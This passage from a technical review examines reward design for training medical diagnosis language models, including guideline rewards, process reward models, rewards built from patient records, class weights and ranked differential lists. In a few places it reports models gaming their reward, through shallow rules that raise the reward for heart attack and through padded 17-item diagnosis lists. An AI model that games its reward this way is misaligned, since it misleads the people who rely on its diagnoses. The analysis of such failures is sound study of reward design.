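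The Sepsis-3 definition relies on the SOFA score, which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the ratings. A patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the total rises by at least 2 points. Staniek and colleagues used intensive-care records to automatically write out every step of this calculation for two consecutive days. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to produce the same steps from the first day's measurements alone, so it had to forecast the second day's measurements.

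They then checked separately whether each step followed from the previous one under the rule and whether it matched what happened to the patient.

On the first question, the trained model scored about 0.97 or higher for every organ system. A 70-billion-parameter model with the full rules in its prompt scored between 0.30 and 0.86 on the first day's organ ratings.

On the second question, the results were poor. The best version, which added a dedicated forecasting model, predicted the next day's SOFA total correctly only 24% of the time. It identified 39% of the patients who developed sepsis, and its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.31. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, lower than the 92.7% it would have reached by predicting "no sepsis" for everyone, since only 7.3% of the test patients had sepsis.

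The model had learned the rule but was applying it to wrong forecasts, so a reward for correct inference alone would have been nearly maximal. Similarly, a model that correctly applies the guideline's dissection rule will still miss the torn aorta if it wrongly assumes that the man with chest pain has equal pulses.

### Checking reasoning against retrieved text

Most clinical reasoning can't be written as a program. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to judge reasoning written in ordinary language. Fan and colleagues later used this model's scores as the reward in PROSE.

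Its training data began with about 11,700 exam questions, mostly from MedQA. For each question, a language model wrote 16 attempts in numbered steps, and a search found relevant passages in clinical guidelines, textbooks, a medical reference work and a collection on rare diseases. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged each attempt using the question, the correct answer and the passages, and marked each step 1 or 0. The labelling cost about $20.

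Earlier methods labelled a step by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. On hard questions, this penalizes good early steps because the model goes wrong later. Yun and colleagues compared their own labels and those from the older methods with marks given by a physician and two senior medical students. On hard questions, their labels had a correlation of 0.71 with these marks, compared with at most 0.34 for the older methods. The comparison covered only 180 steps from six questions.

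An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then learned to predict the judge's marks from the question, passages and steps, without the correct answer. If *y* is the judge's mark and *r* is the predicted probability that a step is correct, training minimizes the sum over steps of

−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)]

A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 if the judge accepted the step and 2.3 if the judge rejected it, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. As in PROSE, a whole attempt gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

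The paper's subtitle calls these rewards "guideline-verified", which slightly overstates the role of guidelines. Guidelines were only one of the four collections. The judge also had instructions to reject any explanation that didn't match the correct answer, so the labels depended partly on the exam key.

Yun and colleagues mainly used Med-PRM to choose among answers. On MedQA, Llama was right 68.8% of the time on average. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 74.9%, and weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores raised it to 78.2%. So the reward model accounted for about a third of the gain, and the rest came from taking the most common answer.

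Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on the answers that Med-PRM ranked highest. The fine-tuned model averaged 62.9% across seven tests when it gave a single answer, compared with 64.8% for the original. It did better only when Med-PRM or a vote chose among many answers. The researchers did not explore reinforcement learning in depth.

### How well reward models find clinical errors

A process reward helps only if the reward model can tell good steps from bad ones. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 6,500 correct pieces of reasoning and a corrupted version of each. Language models inserted the errors, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. Two physicians independently labelled a subset and agreed on 84.7% of the steps.

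In one example, the corrupted reasoning includes a made-up blood-test result and relies on it twice, but still reaches the right diagnosis of immature teratoma, an ovarian tumour. An outcome reward would reinforce all of this reasoning, including the made-up result.

The benchmark's score averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognizing correct ones. A model that accepts every step gets 38.5. The table gives scores for Med-PRM, for GPT-5.4 (the best of the models that Zheng and colleagues simply prompted to find errors) and for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on similar examples. Many pieces of reasoning contain several errors, so the rows overlap:

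| Error inserted | Med-PRM | GPT-5.4 | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 57.1 | 68.0 | 87.5 |
| Circular argument | 55.6 | 75.4 | 88.1 |
| False medical fact | 58.5 | 75.9 | 85.2 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.5 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| Patient's circumstances ignored | 55.7 | 76.8 | 86.8 |
| Overconfident claim | 56.1 | 75.1 | 86.2 |
| Safety check removed | 57.1 | 78.0 | 85.1 |
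| Invented finding | 59.4 | 75.2 | 86.4 |
| Cause or time order reversed | 58.7 | 75.9 | 85.3 |
| Necessary earlier step removed | 55.7 | 75.8 | 84.1 |
| Misleading detail added | 55.0 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| Alternatives dismissed | 53.2 | 79.6 | 89.3 |
| Number altered | 57.9 | 77.8 | 88.3 |
| Differential diagnosis narrowed | 53.8 | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| Overall | 56.1 | 75.4 | 86.6 |

Med-PRM found 83.8% of the wrong steps, more than GPT-5.4 did. Its overall score is low because it also rejected many correct steps, more than half of them by our calculation from the published figures. These false alarms do less damage in GRPO if they lower the scores of all answers to a case equally, because the order of the answers stays the same. But if they affect only some correct answers, a single false alarm can give a good answer a low score, because each answer is scored by its lowest-scoring step.

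The trained Qwen model rejected far fewer correct steps, but it still had trouble detecting omissions. It caught 97.5% of steps with altered numbers, 68.8% of those with a safety error and only 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. If the sentence about comparing the man's pulses is deleted, every remaining sentence may still be true, so a reward model that scores sentences has to detect that something is missing. Training on examples with safety errors raised the detection of such errors by 20 percentage points, but it also caused false alarms on another 1.6% of correct reasoning.

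The trained model found errors well, but that did not make it good at choosing answers. Zheng and colleagues had it pick the best of 64 answers in six settings, and a plain majority vote did better in five of them. Using the model's scores to weight the vote helped in all six, but by at most 1.1 points. The errors it found were also constructed, and the mistakes that lead a policy to a wrong diagnosis may look different.

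Med-PRM also cannot check claims against images, because its inputs are all text. If a policy writes that the man's X-ray is normal, Med-PRM can check what follows from that claim but not the claim itself. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge a reference explanation for each image. The judge accepts a sentence that either agrees with the explanation or helps to reach the correct answer, so it can also accept valid reasoning that differs from the explanation.

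Jung and colleagues found that early mistakes tend to cause later ones. When the final answer is wrong, they therefore give each invalid step *k* out of *K* an advantage of

−|*A*| × exp(1 − (*k* − 1)/(*K* − 1))

where *A* is the ordinary GRPO advantage. In a five-step explanation, an error in the first step gets about 2.7 times the penalty of one in the last. This training improved one 8-billion-parameter model on four of five unfamiliar image tests, including a rise from 31.2% to 40.6% on one radiology set, and lowered its score on the fifth from 10.8% to 7.8%. They also report a fall in early failures from 58.6% to 13.4%, but the reward uses the same criteria for a valid step as their analysis of failures, so that figure is weaker evidence. And writing reference explanations takes far more work than retrieving a guideline.

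A reward could also check reasoning against a knowledge graph, in which each link joins two clinical facts and a path leads from the findings to a diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues built such graphs to decide where to insert errors. They kept a link only if at least two of three language models had extracted it, and they removed shortcuts between facts that a longer path already connected. A reward for matching paths in such a graph could therefore be brittle. If applied strictly, it would give no credit to an experienced doctor who takes a shortcut by going straight from a ripping pain to a suspected dissection.

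### When following the guideline is wrong

A guideline reward trains a model to apply recommendations, and for some patients that isn't the same as getting the diagnosis right.

The simplest case is an unusual presentation. If the man with the torn aorta has equal pulses, the program above returns "not established". This is consistent with the recommendation, which only describes when dissection is very likely. But a policy trained on thousands of such labels could learn to treat a missing sign as reassurance. A more careful designer would have the second branch return a recommendation for further tests, which goes beyond the sentence in the guideline.

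Guideline rules are harder to apply to patients with several diseases. Staniek and colleagues describe a 75-year-old man whose urine output is about to fall sharply. His kidney rating rises from 0 to 4, which raises his SOFA total from 5 to 9, and the rule classifies him as septic. They then tested an exception that leaves out the kidney rating for patients with chronic kidney disease. If the same man has a diagnosis code for that disease, his total stays at 5 and the rule doesn't classify him as septic.

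The model learned exceptions like this perfectly, even for diagnosis codes that weren't in its training data. But Staniek and colleagues made up the exception because experts have no consensus on how existing diseases should change the score. If an infection really is destroying the man's remaining kidney function, the exception keeps that damage out of his score.

Recommendations can also conflict. For example, the antiplatelet drugs recommended for a coronary emergency would endanger a patient with a torn aorta. Each recommendation makes sense as a separate program, but every MedGuideX question tests only one program, so the reward doesn't measure whether the policy can decide which of two conflicting recommendations should take priority.

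Guidelines also go out of date. Earlier studies of sepsis prediction labelled patients by an older definition, Sepsis-2, so the same record could count as a case in one study and not in another. Keeping the newest of several matching documents, as Shen and colleagues did, removes some old advice, but even the newest document may be out of date. Their reward also gives one point for every recommendation, regardless of how strong the evidence for it is.

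Finally, the evidence behind a guideline may not cover the patient being treated. *Guideline-Driven LLM Boosts Sepsis Mortality Prediction* describes a model trained on one set of adult sepsis guidelines, which raised doubts about its use for children, in obstetrics and outside Western health systems. A developer could restrict the reward to the patients a guideline covers, but the model would then get no training signal on how to treat the others.

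One argument for guideline rewards is that these faults are at least visible. A doctor who disagrees with the second branch of the dissection program can rewrite it in a minute, and the developer can then regenerate the questions. Nobody can inspect a learned reward model that way. Developers can update Med-PRM in a different way, by replacing an old guideline in its library. They don't need to retrain it, because it reads its passages afresh each time.

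This is a good argument, but the experiments test only parts of it. Shen and colleagues used automated checks on their programs, but those checks can miss a recommendation that the language model misread from the start, and the reward would then apply the wrong rule exactly. Staniek and colleagues' exceptions show that a model can learn an amended rule if the training data contain it, but not that a model already trained on an old rule will drop it. Yun and colleagues did not swap one edition of a guideline for another to see whether Med-PRM's scores changed accordingly.

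MedGuideX improved on real cases after training only on guideline recommendations, which is some evidence that answers that follow guidelines tend to be correct. The 93 answers it newly got wrong could help identify the exceptions. If those patients had unusual symptoms or several diseases, developers would know where the reward needs a source of truth besides guidelines.

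## Rewards built from patient records

Hospital records cover the patients whom guidelines fit badly, along with everybody else. They show what doctors found and concluded over many years, and a developer can extract thousands of labels from them without writing a rule for each disease. But hospitals keep records to treat patients and to get paid, so someone has to decide which entries count as having a disease. (Records can also supply simulated patients, or a list of tests to imitate, which come up later with simulated consultations.)

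### From a record to a label

Hospitals store most diagnoses as codes from a standard list. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) released the coded histories of 6,739 patients at Stanford Medicine. The histories contain 41.6 million entries for diagnoses, procedures, drugs and test results, but no doctors' notes. In six of the dataset's 15 tasks, a model predicts whether a patient will get a first diagnosis of a particular disease.

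The model makes its prediction at 11:59 p.m. on the day a patient leaves hospital. The label is 1 if the first code for the disease appears within the next 365 days, and 0 otherwise. So the model is forecasting what somebody will write in the record. Suppose the man with chest pain goes home with a diagnosis of reflux. His label is 1 if his first heart attack code appears ten months later, but 0 if it appears after thirteen months.

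A label of 0 can mean that the patient stayed healthy, but it can also mean that the patient was never tested, was diagnosed at another hospital, or moved away. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed patients from the training data if their records ended before either the event or the end of the time window. This avoids counting missing information as good health, but the remaining data slightly overstate the risk, because a patient who has the event in month two and leaves in month six stays in the data, while a patient who leaves in month six without the event is removed.

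When a diagnosis code first appears just after discharge, the doctors may already have suspected the disease during the stay. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) therefore removes cases first recorded within seven days of discharge. This removed 93 cases of chronic kidney disease from one set of intensive-care records.

### EHRMind

Lin and colleagues, whose reward formula and drug-dose experiment appeared earlier, call their training method EHRMind. They used it to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on four of the EHRSHOT diseases. The reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

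A complete history can run to more than 10,000 entries, which is too long for most language models. Lin and colleagues kept only the diagnoses and procedures, leaving out laboratory results because they were far too numerous, though informative. The model's input therefore shows that a patient had a scan but not what the scan found. A conventional model still predicted pancreatic cancer quite well from procedures alone, scoring 0.82 on the ranking measure that Ban and colleagues used for aortic dissection. Part of that signal is probably the doctors' own suspicion, since they usually order examinations of the pancreatic duct when they already suspect a problem there.

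The supervised warm-up used 304 to 402 worked examples per disease. GPT-4o received each patient's history with the correct label and wrote reasoning that led to the label without mentioning it. Lin and colleagues kept the examples in which GPT-4o rated itself confident. These explanations start from a known answer, so they may make the evidence look more decisive than it was at the time.

To test whether the untrained model knew enough to learn from reinforcement alone, Lin and colleagues had it answer each training question twelve times. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" will nearly always be right at least once, so they required consistent success. With two possible answers, their conditions work out to at least ten correct attempts out of twelve. The model could not reliably recognize patients who would become ill. For pancreatic cancer, it met the threshold for 79% of patients without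 a later diagnosis but only 13% of those with one, and for heart attack the figures were 47% and 6%.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative cases, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50. The last column gives the best score among four larger models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, none of which was trained on the task.

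| Disease | Positive test labels | Untrained | Reinforcement only | Warm-up only | Both | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 6.8% | 45.5 | 68.2 | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| High blood lipids | 13.1% | 45.8 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 62.5 | 59.7 |
| High blood pressure | 12.7% | 48.8 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 65.5 | 62.2 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 54.8 | 81.8 | 69.9 | 80.4 | 70.7 |

The warm-up helped most with high blood lipids and high blood pressure, where the untrained model had answered the fewest questions correctly overall, but did not help with the other two. In Lin and colleagues' medical calculation experiments, the number of questions the untrained model could solve explained almost all of the variation in how much reinforcement learning improved each category (*R*² = 0.91). Even the full method had trouble with risk and severity scores whose formulas were missing from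 the training data.

Reinforcement learning alone also made the model's explanations much shorter. GPT-4o preferred the explanations from the version with the warm-up for all four diseases, but this is weak evidence because GPT-4o had written the examples that version imitated. Lin and colleagues suggest that, for heart attack, the model may have learned shallow rules that raise the reward without improving its reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that rule-based rewards can't be hacked.

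### Rare diseases and class weights

When a disease is rare, a policy that always answers "no" does well, like the policy that answers "not cardiac" to everyone with chest pain. If 2% of patients have the disease, always answering "no" earns an average reward of 0.98. A policy that tries to detect the disease has difficulty beating this, because each extra case it finds may come with several false alarms.

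The usual remedy is to give a larger reward for a correct "yes". Let that reward be *w*, let a correct "no" earn 1, and let errors earn 0. If a patient has probability *p* of being positive, "yes" has an expected reward of *wp* and "no" has 1 − *p*. The policy should therefore answer "yes" when

*p* > 1/(1 + *w*)

With *w* = 1, the threshold is 50%. Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency gives *w* = 0.98/0.02 = 49, and the threshold falls to 2%. The policy then raises an alarm for everybody whose risk is above average. Here are four invented policies for 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the disease:

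| Policy | Cases found | False alarms | Total reward, *w* = 1 | Total reward, *w* = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Cautious | 10 | 20 | 970 | 1,450 |
| Sensitive | 18 | 196 | 802 | 1,666 |
| Always "yes" | 20 | 980 | 20 | 980 |

The sensitive policy earns more reward than doing nothing only when the weights are applied, and 92% of its alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A repeat blood pressure reading is a minor burden, but a suspicion of pancreatic cancer can lead to scans, invasive tests and weeks of fear.

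Inverse frequency is a poor way to choose the weight because it ignores harm. A weight of 49 treats one missed case as equal in harm to 49 false alarms, whatever the disease. In EHRSHOT's test data, about 0.9% of the labels for celiac disease are positive, compared with 6.8% for heart attack. Inverse-frequency weights would be about 105 and 14, so the reward for predicting a future case of celiac disease would be over seven times the reward for predicting a future heart attack. A designer who cares about safety should set the weight from the relative harm of the two errors and use the frequency only to check how many false alarms will follow.

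Another problem with class weights is that GRPO cancels them when it normalizes rewards within each group. All the answers in a group concern the same patient, so the correct ones all have the same weight. If a positive patient's rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 are multiplied by 49, the mean and standard deviation both rise from 0.5 to 24.5, and the advantages are still +1, −1, −1 and +1. For the weight to have any effect, the developer must apply it to the advantage after this calculation or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

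Xiao and colleagues trained a small model of patient records (not a language model) to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Patients who didn't return outnumbered those who did by about four to one. Training on all of them pushed the model towards "no" and lowered its ranking score from 0.739 to 0.714. They then gave a reward of 1 for a correct "yes" and 0.25 for a correct "no", but the bias remained and the score fell to 0.698. The reweighting probably failed because their algorithm standardizes rewards within each patient's group, so the weights should have cancelled out almost exactly. Xiao and colleagues instead conclude that simple reweighting isn't enough.

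Discarding negative cases until the two classes were equal raised the score to 0.752. Lin and colleagues balanced their training data in the same way. Balancing acts like a class weight because it shows the policy a larger share of positive patients, and it has a similar drawback. From the scores that Lin and colleagues published for pancreatic cancer, we estimate that the fully trained EHRMind model found about 38 of the 56 positive cases among the 2,220 test labels and raised about 140 false alarms, so nearly four out of five alarms were false. GPT-4o found about 24 cases with about 50 false alarms. EHRMind has much better balanced accuracy, but a clinic with few scanners might still prefer GPT-4o. Both have lower overall accuracy than always answering "no", which would be correct for 97.5% of the labels.

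### DiaLLM

*DiaLLMs* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts class weights directly into the reward. Its system, DiaLLM, turns coded records into conversations and uses the patient's age and sex to convert numerical results into statements such as "creatinine is normal". At each turn the policy either requests another laboratory test or stops, and a classifier then predicts the diagnoses.

The confirmation reward is meant to give credit for a test that makes the recorded diagnosis look more likely. It uses cross-entropy, CE, which for a single diagnosis is −log of the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better. The reward after turn *t* should be

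CE before the test − CE after the test

If a troponin result raises the probability of the right diagnosis from 0.2 to 0.6, cross-entropy (CE) falls from 1.61 to 0.51, so the reward for the test is 1.10. The reward is 0 if the result leaves the probability unchanged.

When the conversation ends, the class-sensitive reward adds up the following over the patient's recorded diagnoses:

−(1/frequency of the diagnosis) × CE

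If the classifier gives a recorded diagnosis a probability of 0.6, the policy loses about 26 points when 2% of patients have that diagnosis and 2.6 points when 20% have it. The policy therefore gains most by gathering evidence for rare diagnoses. DiaLLM trains with PPO, which doesn't rescale rewards patient by patient, so rare diagnoses keep their greater weight during training.

The paper prints both formulas with the sign reversed. As printed, they would reward wrong final diagnoses and tests that mislead the classifier. The error is presumably only in the write-up, because the trained system did well, but anyone who copies the formulas would need to correct the signs.

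Ren and colleagues tested DiaLLM on records of metabolic, respiratory and circulatory disease. Its diagnostic F1 scores in multi-turn conversations ranged from 73.6 to 75.4, compared with 56.7 to 60.2 for the best alternatives, which were language models with a small trained classifier on top. The rewards account for only part of this lead. On the respiratory records, F1 fell from 75.1 to 69.5 without the class-sensitive reward and to 71.3 without the confirmation reward. Translating the codes and test results into ordinary language mattered more. The F1 scores don't show how many false alarms the weights caused.

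### EAG-RL

A label doesn't show which of the hundreds of entries in a record mattered. *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gets that information from ConCare, a small network that makes predictions from patient records and gives each feature an attention weight. The paper's method, EAG-RL, rewards a language model for naming the features to which ConCare gives the most weight. The tasks are predicting death in hospital and readmission within 30 days, so this is evidence about records in general more than about diagnosis.

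The reward is

0.6 × prediction score + 0.4 × overlap

The prediction score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, plus a bonus if that probability is above 50%. The overlap is the Jaccard similarity, introduced earlier, between the two lists of features.

An answer with a worse forecast can earn a higher reward if it lists more of the same features as ConCare. Suppose a patient died, and the language model and ConCare each list five features. If the model puts the risk of death at 45% and shares two features with ConCare, the overlap is 2/8 and the reward is about −0.38. If it puts the risk at 30% but lists all five of ConCare's features, the reward is about −0.32.

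With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, EAG-RL scored 77.2 out of 100 on the ranking measure for deaths in MIMIC-IV, a large set of American hospital records. Without the overlap term, it scored 75.6. The test set had 200 patients, of whom 17 died, and the scores had standard deviations of 4 to 5 points, so the benefit of the overlap term is uncertain. For readmissions, the full method scored 61.1 and its supervised first stage alone scored 60.0.

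EAG-RL trains the language model to cite the features that ConCare attends to, whether or not they matter clinically. If doctors order a test mainly for patients who already worry them, ConCare may attend to the test as a sign of that worry, and EAG-RL will reward the language model for citing it as a medical reason. If ConCare gives little attention to a feature that matters in an unusual patient, naming that feature lowers the overlap. Fang and colleagues assume that ConCare's attention reflects clinical importance, which is a strong assumption without asking doctors to check the lists. The reward also depends on the features that the language model writes down, which may not be the ones that determined its prediction.

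But the language model doesn't inherit all of ConCare's weaknesses. When Fang and colleagues shuffled the order of features in the test records, ConCare's performance dropped sharply, but EAG-RL's did not.

### When the code is not the disease

All three methods reward the model for predicting what the record contains. How much this helps patients depends on how closely the record tracks their illnesses, and records track some diseases poorly.

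Sepsis is a well-measured example. In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data, 2009-2014*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) compared codes with a review of patients' full medical records. Explicit sepsis codes identified only 32.3% of the patients who had sepsis (confidence interval 24% to 43%). Of the patients with a code, 75.2% had sepsis.

These error rates are high enough that a plain outcome reward scores a useless policy above a perfect diagnostician. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, about 43 will have a sepsis code, and 11 of those codes will be wrong. A perfect diagnostician disagrees with the label for the 68 uncoded sepsis patients and the 11 wrongly coded ones, so her average reward is 0.921. A policy that always answers "no" disagrees only with the 43 codes and gets 0.957. Class weights would put the diagnostician ahead, but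 the highest-scoring policy would still be one that reproduces the hospital's coding, including its mistakes.

Billing codes can come to match patients' illnesses less closely over time, partly because American hospitals are often paid more for a patient with a serious coded condition. This gives them a reason to look for such conditions and to code borderline cases generously. Between 2009 and 2014, the rate of sepsis in billing codes rose by about 10% a year, while the rate by clinical criteria barely changed. Greater awareness of sepsis probably also contributed to the rise in coded cases. A policy trained on codes from 2014 would have learned a different threshold for sepsis from one trained on codes from 2009, although the disease was the same.

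Doctors' errors also enter the labels. Ban and colleagues reported that doctors initially misdiagnose about a third of aortic dissections. The one-year window can correct some of these mistakes. If the man with chest pain is sent home with a diagnosis of reflux and a surgeon finds the torn aorta a week later, the label for dissection would be 1, and training would reward a policy that predicted it on the first day. A seven-day exclusion could remove this case, however. If he instead dies at home and nobody looks for the cause, the label stays at 0 and the same prediction earns no reward.

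Unequal access to care makes the errors in diagnostic labels systematic. For example, if 10% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, doctors might diagnose 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other, perhaps because people in the second group live far from a clinic or can't afford the tests. The labeled rates would then be 9% and 6%. A policy that learns these labels well will treat the second group as a third less likely to have the disease, and more data of the same kind will make it more confident in that error.

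The best-known demonstration of this problem involved a risk score rather than a language model or reinforcement learning. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

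The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its scores against the costs it was trained to predict would not have revealed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with other measures of health, including blood pressure and blood sugar control. They then worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, which reduced the bias by 84%.

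Developers who train on diagnosis codes could make a similar comparison. For high blood pressure, they could count the patients in each group who have repeated high readings but no code. Correcting those labels would remove some of the false negatives, but only among patients whose blood pressure had been measured.

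## Rewarding a ranked list of possible diagnoses

An exam key or a diagnosis code usually names one disease, and most of the rewards so far score a single answer. Early in a case, a doctor works with a differential diagnosis, a list of possible diseases, because the same symptoms fit several diseases and she wants to rule out the dangerous ones even when they are unlikely. A single suggestion can also mislead the doctor. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which clinicians who saw a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia became more likely to adopt it, even against their own first impression.

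A reward for a ranked list has to set how much credit to give the correct diagnosis in, say, third place, and how much to penalize the wrong ones around it. The policy lists everything if the penalty is too small, and drops unlikely but deadly diseases if it is too large.

### A symptom checker that counted severe diseases

In *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022), Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues built CASANDE, a small network (not a language model). It asks a patient up to 30 questions and then assigns probabilities to 49 diseases. They trained it on more than a million synthetic patients from *DDXPlus* (2022), which Fan and colleagues later used to test exam-trained models. In this dataset, each patient has a reference differential and each disease has a severity flag.

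When the questioning ends, CASANDE receives

−CE(prediction, reference) + (severe diseases found ÷ severe diseases in the reference)

CE is cross-entropy, as in DiaLLM, but here it compares two whole lists of probabilities. The second term counts the severe diseases that have a probability above 1% in both lists. If the reference has two severe diseases above 1% and the prediction has only one of them above 1%, the prediction earns half a point.

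A separate severity reward applies during the conversation. Let *S* be the number of severe diseases that are in neither list. Whenever a patient's answer changes *S*, the network receives

0.75 × (0.99 × *S* after the answer − *S* before it)

This encourages questions that rule out severe diseases the patient's symptoms don't support. Two further rewards favor early questions that change the probabilities a lot and later questions that bring them closer to the reference.

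Fansi Tchango and colleagues also trained a version on each patient's single true disease. The severe-disease score in the last column balances how many of the reference's severe diseases the list includes against how many of the others it leaves out. All figures are percentages:

| Training target | True disease ranked first | True disease anywhere in list | F1 for the whole list | Severe-disease score |
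|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full differential | 69.7 | 99.8 | 94.2 | 73.9 |
| Single disease | 98.8 | 99.5 | 30.8 | 10.6 |

The single-disease version scores almost perfectly on the usual measure, but it fails to reproduce the list of severe diseases that a doctor would want to consider. The other version ranks the true disease first less often, partly because the true disease isn't always the most likely entry in the reference differential.

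CASANDE also beat three other systems trained on the full differential. The highest whole-list score among them was 83.7, and a different system had the highest severe-disease score, 69.4. But the added rewards explain little of CASANDE's lead. Its severe-disease score was 73.9 with all of them and 73.6 with none. Removing only the end-of-conversation reward, which contains the credit for severe diseases, raised the score slightly, to 74.2. The reward had little influence because it trained only the choice of questions and the decision to stop. A separate part of the network produced the list, and it learned by imitating the reference differentials.

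A doctor reviewed 20 conversations and mostly agreed that they would help him form a differential diagnosis (4.2 out of 5). He could not definitively judge the predicted diseases because in practice he considers far more than 49.

### Rewards that encourage long lists

A language model generates the list of diagnoses itself, so the reward directly affects the list. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with three rewards for such lists. The first gave credit for the right diagnosis anywhere in the list, and the resulting lists averaged 5.9 entries. The second used reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and the lists averaged 17 entries. The third was a version of reciprocal rank that used a judge, and the lists averaged 4.5 entries.

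Reciprocal rank encourages long lists. For example, a younger patient with chest pain might have a 50% chance of a muscle strain, 30% of reflux, 10% of a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and 10% of something else. The answer "strain" has an expected reward of 0.50. Adding reflux in second place raises it to 0.65, and adding the embolism in third raises it to 0.68. The reward therefore favors listing the embolism, but it also favors adding any other disease with even a slight chance of being right.

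The 17-entry lists contained the right diagnosis 61.6% of the time, only slightly more often than the 4.5-entry lists (60.9%). Taveekitworachai and colleagues treat unusually long lists as a possible sign that a model is gaming the reward.

### A reward that falls as the list grows

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Hua, Hu and colleagues, describes a reward that discourages such lists. Their model works on pathology cases, where the diagnosis depends on tissue samples. It reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, ranks up to ten possible diagnoses, and requests further laboratory tests. It gives a final diagnosis once it has the results.

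If the right diagnosis is in position *i* of a list of *n*, the diagnostic reward is

exp(−*i*/τ) ÷ [exp(−1/τ) + exp(−2/τ) + … + exp(−*n*/τ)]

The reward depends on where the correct diagnosis appears in the list, and is 0 if it doesn't appear. The temperature τ controls how quickly the reward falls from one position to the next. Hua and colleagues set τ to 0.8 for cases with only the initial information and 1.5 for cases with test results. In a list of three, the positions are worth 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06 when τ is 0.8, and 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15 when τ is 1.5.

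A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model acts as the judge. It adds an examination bonus of 0.1 if the requested tests could distinguish between the listed diseases, and it subtracts 0.3 if it detects reward hacking. A badly formatted answer earns none of this and loses 0.5 for each formatting error.

The policy was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on 959 Chinese cases from a teaching website and a pathology journal. Of these, 287 included real test results and 384 included a reference differential diagnosis.

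Hua and colleagues tested it on 110 public English cases, mostly complex or atypical, and 276 Chinese cases used to train resident doctors. A simulator filled in test results that the case reports lacked. The figures are percentages of cases, averaged over three judges (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Max and GPT-5):

| Model | Right diagnosis in initial list | Right final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 49.3 | 31.4 |
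| Qwen2.5, 72B | 62.4 | 45.0 |
| QwQ, 32B (a general reasoning model) | 63.6 | 48.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 7B | 49.6 | 30.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 32B | 63.6 | 48.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B | 64.8 | 38.2 |

Reinforcement learning worked much better than supervised fine-tuning for models of the same size. The small model's initial lists were about as good as those of much larger models, but it was clearly worse at choosing the final diagnosis.

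The list scores warrant some caution because a longer list has more chances to include the right diagnosis, and Hua and colleagues give average lengths only for versions of their own model. The test judges also accepted "a close approximation" of the diagnosis, so they may have counted some vague entries as correct.

One of those judges, Qwen2.5-Max, belongs to the same model family as the training judge. On the English cases, the trained model's lists beat those of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen by 25.2 points when Qwen2.5-Max graded them and by 14.6 points when GPT-5 did. The two judges nearly agreed on the Chinese cases. A human expert who graded 50 cases found the right diagnosis in 68% of the model's initial lists and agreed reasonably well with the judges (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

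### Why a single guess earns the most

Hua and colleagues prove that their reward is higher when the right diagnosis is nearer the top of the list, and that if two lists have it in the same position, the shorter list gets a higher reward. Both proofs compare lists that contain the right diagnosis. But a policy produces its list without access to the right diagnosis, so shortening the list may raise the reward but risks removing the right answer.

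Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the disease in position *i* is the right diagnosis, and let *w*ᵢ be the value of that position. The expected diagnostic reward is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The position values are positive and add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the probabilities and can't exceed the largest of them. A list therefore never has a higher expected diagnostic reward than its most likely diagnosis would have alone, at any temperature.

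For the younger patient at a temperature of 0.8, "strain" alone has an expected reward of 0.50. The list of strain, reflux and embolism has

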